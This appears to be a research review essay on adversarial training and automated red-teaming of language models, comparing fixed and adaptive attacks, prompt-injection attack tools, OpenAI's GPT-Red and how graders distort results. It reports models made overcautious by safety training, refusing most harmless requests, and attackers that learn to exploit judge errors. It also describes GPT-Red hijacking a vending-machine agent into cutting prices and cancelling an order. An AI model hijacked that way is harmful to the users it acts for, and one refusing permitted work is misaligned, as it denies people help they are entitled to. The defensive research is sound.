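*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. AdvGame's results show how large this effect is for particular models. Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders and a version of Liu and colleagues' method with fixed attacks and then with three established adaptive methods. The table gives the success rate of the fixed attacks and of whichever adaptive method did best. Both tests use HarmBench, though not exactly the same requests.

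| Defender | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 61.6% | 25.0% | 49.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 16.8% | 40.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 25.3% | 7.4% | 24.4% |

The fixed tests ranked the three defenders correctly, so they are useful for choosing between them. But they made the defenders look stronger than they were, much as cyber ranges without defenders do for attackers. They understated how often attacks could succeed, by a larger factor for better defenders. An adaptive attacker doubled the success rate against the original Qwen model and raised it more than fivefold against AdvGame. The larger increase came from a method that needs access to the model's internal workings. The best method without such access succeeded 10% of the time, about twice the fixed rate.

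### More successful attacks can mean worse training

He et al. tested the assumption that a red-teaming tool with a higher success rate produces better training data for the defender. They ran two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. They then attacked both copies with three methods that neither copy had been trained against. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts behind the percentages.

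| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which attacks succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked after retraining, under the strongest new attack | 19 of 40 tasks | 11 of 40 tasks |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defender. With only 40 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested. The tasks were also deliberately hard for the defender, since simple attacks had worked on all 40 before any retraining.

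He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it gets the most reward by reusing it. Suppose there are ten ways to hijack an agent. A tool that finds 4,000 examples spread over five of them prepares the defender for more kinds of attack than one that finds 7,000 examples of only two.

Both tools encouraged variety by measuring differences in text, so the attacker could score well by rewording an old strategy. This is the clearest case in red-teaming of scoring that encouraged behaviour its designers didn't want, as the penalties for slow patches did in the Cyber Grand Challenge. PIPETTE instead gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy unlike those already found. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their attempts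 around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the hard tasks.

Training against a defender that adapts can also make attacks more varied, because tactics that used to work stop earning the attacker a reward. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against an unchanging defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When they trained the two together, no tactic made up more than 30%.

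### Does the newest opponent push out the old ones?

In the network simulations, a retrained defender lost slightly more points to its old attackers, and in Core War, training against several past winners reduced cycling. The red-teaming evidence also supports training against varied opponents, but most of it concerns forgetting by the attacker.

Wallace and colleagues first trained an attacker against a single defender that was also learning, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then used many defenders with different strengths, which gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weakness. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

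During one long run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned, then recovered as the attacker found something new. This pattern could mean that the two were cycling through the same strategies, so the researchers matched attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, early or late, which is good evidence that the attacker was improving rather than cycling.

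GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition. The automatic grader counted one attack as successful, but a person found that this was a mistake. Training on newer machine-written attacks evidently hadn't made the model vulnerable to these older, human-written ones. A fuller test would save attackers from every stage of training and run them all against the final defender.

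### The cost in usefulness

In Liu and colleagues' table, safety training without ordinary conversation cut the model's preference score from about 37% to between 21% and 23%. Training against fixed attacks had almost the same effect as joint training, so joint training didn't cause the drop. Adding ordinary conversation to the training restored the score but reversed part of the safety gain, raising harmful answers from 27.2% to 37.2%.

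The private reasoning that the researchers taught the model to do before each answer may explain much of the lost quality. A jointly trained version without this step scored 37.7% with no extra conversation, and gave harmful answers to 30.8% of disguised requests. But without the reasoning, Llama 3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

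After AdvGame training, the Llama model answered 69.9% of harmless requests that were written to look harmful, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which fits their Qwen model (down from 100% to 94.4%) much better. On another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model became a little more willing to help. It also kept its general knowledge and improved on a test of difficult instructions.

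An older method that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1-8B. But it also made the model refuse almost all of one set of harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Training a model to resist attacks does not always make it less useful. Zorz reports that a Qwen3-4B agent finished 64.95% of tasks when nobody was attacking, up from 61.86% before it was trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE rewards the agent for completing the user's task as well as resisting the attack, and gives feedback on individual parts of its reasoning and actions. A single pass or fail for the whole task can teach an agent to give up early. Developers therefore have some control over how much usefulness a model loses, but only if they measure it on the kinds of request that an overcautious model would refuse.

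### Red-teaming in production

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker tries each idea on a simulated copy of the agent, studies the result and revises the attack before submitting it. It can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. The attacker found a new class of prompt injection, and OpenAI sent all Atlas users a retrained agent and stronger safeguards. The company still thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

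By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, which took about as much computing to train as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent flagship model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the 2025 competition's test environments, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and then got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

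OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside other defenders, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6. Because GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 did not train together, the production process is closer to taking turns, and each new model gives the next attacker a harder opponent.

Anthropic said in late 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's 84% seems to contradict this, but part of its advantage came from testing attacks on the target and revising them. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could write only one attack, and much better when it could experiment. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

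Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser show how much depends on safeguards outside the model. An adaptive attacker succeeded on 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% when separate classifiers also scanned the content it read. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

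1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰,

or about 76%. But the successes may have clustered. Anthropic made between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each result, so 1.4% is at most about 45 successes, few enough to have all come from one badly defended environment. A per-attempt rate can't distinguish a small weakness everywhere from a large one in a single place.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, reports that the model's agent safety improved most in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The model could still have a small weakness in the browser, since a model that failed in 2% of scenarios would pass all 129 about 7% of the time.

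Laboratories also continue to search for jailbreaks after release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single GPU. The company runs automated red-teaming throughout deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, its staff reproduce it, respond and test again.

### Retraining is not a patch

A software patch changes particular lines of code, so a programmer can often work out which inputs it affects. Retraining adjusts a model's parameters to make some behaviour less likely, and nobody can list the inputs for which it worked. Developers have to estimate the scope of the repair by testing, and the estimates for GPT-5.6 vary widely:

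| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in a copy of the 2025 competition | Under 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

The last group is deliberately difficult, since it includes the strongest half of one collection of attacks, and grading errors prevent any model from scoring perfectly. Even so, the range suggests that a company can nearly eliminate one kind of failure and still know little about related kinds. It is also unclear whether a language model has a limited number of flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument for an eventual defensive advantage requires.

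In other ways, retraining favours the defender more than patching does. If a company keeps its model's parameters private, retraining reveals less to attackers, who can only compare how the old and new versions behave. A company that hosts its own model can also replace it for every user at once, so customers have nothing to install. Neither advantage applies to models that people download and run themselves.

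### When the judge is wrong

In a hacking contest, an exploit either takes control of a program or it doesn't. Some prompt injections can be tested just as clearly, because a program can check whether the agent sent a file or changed a price. The comparison with software security is weaker for jailbreaks, because deciding whether an answer is harmful or a refusal is reasonable requires judgement.

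An attacker that learns from a judge's scores will exploit the judge's mistakes if doing so earns rewards. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often steered defenders into ambiguous cases, where the grader recorded a violation although the defender had done nothing clearly wrong. Paulus and colleagues compared a judge that scored each answer separately with one that compared answers. Both attacker and defender scored better during training with the first judge, but the defender trained with it was far less safe on outside tests.

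The problem gets worse as the target improves. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of good answers as failures, and the attacker makes 10,000 attempts:

| Target's true failure rate | Real failures | False alarms | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 70 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

An attacker trained against a weak target learns almost entirely from real successes. If the judge stays the same but the target is very strong, the attacker mostly learns to find errors in the judging, and the defender then trains on those errors too.

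Using a different judge for the final test can reveal whether a model's safety gains depend on the quirks of the judge used in training. Liu and colleagues did this and still found large gains. They also trained a model with one judge and tested it with another from a different family, which again rated it safer than the original model. These checks make it unlikely that their results mainly reflect one judge's quirks, but they can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

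### Blind spots that both sides share

In automated red-teaming, the attacker and target are often the same model or closely related ones, whereas Xandra and Mayhem came from different teams with different ideas about how to find flaws. Liu and colleagues used one model as both attacker and target. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used it to train GPT-5.6. In AdvGame's Qwen experiments, the attacker, defender and judge all came from the same model family.

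Related models may have the same blind spots. If neither the attacker nor the judge identifies a type of request as dangerous, no failures of that type enter the training data, and the attack success rate falls towards zero while the weakness remains. None of these studies measures how common this is, and a shared blind spot is hard to find using the models that share it.

How much a weakness missed by automated red-teaming matters depends on who attacks after release. An outsider who searches with a similar model may miss it too, in which case the defender loses nothing, but a person or a model with very different training may find it immediately. Developers could estimate the risk by having several unrelated attackers search the same target separately and counting how many failures only one of them found. If most failures were found by only one attacker, there are probably many others that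 none of them found.
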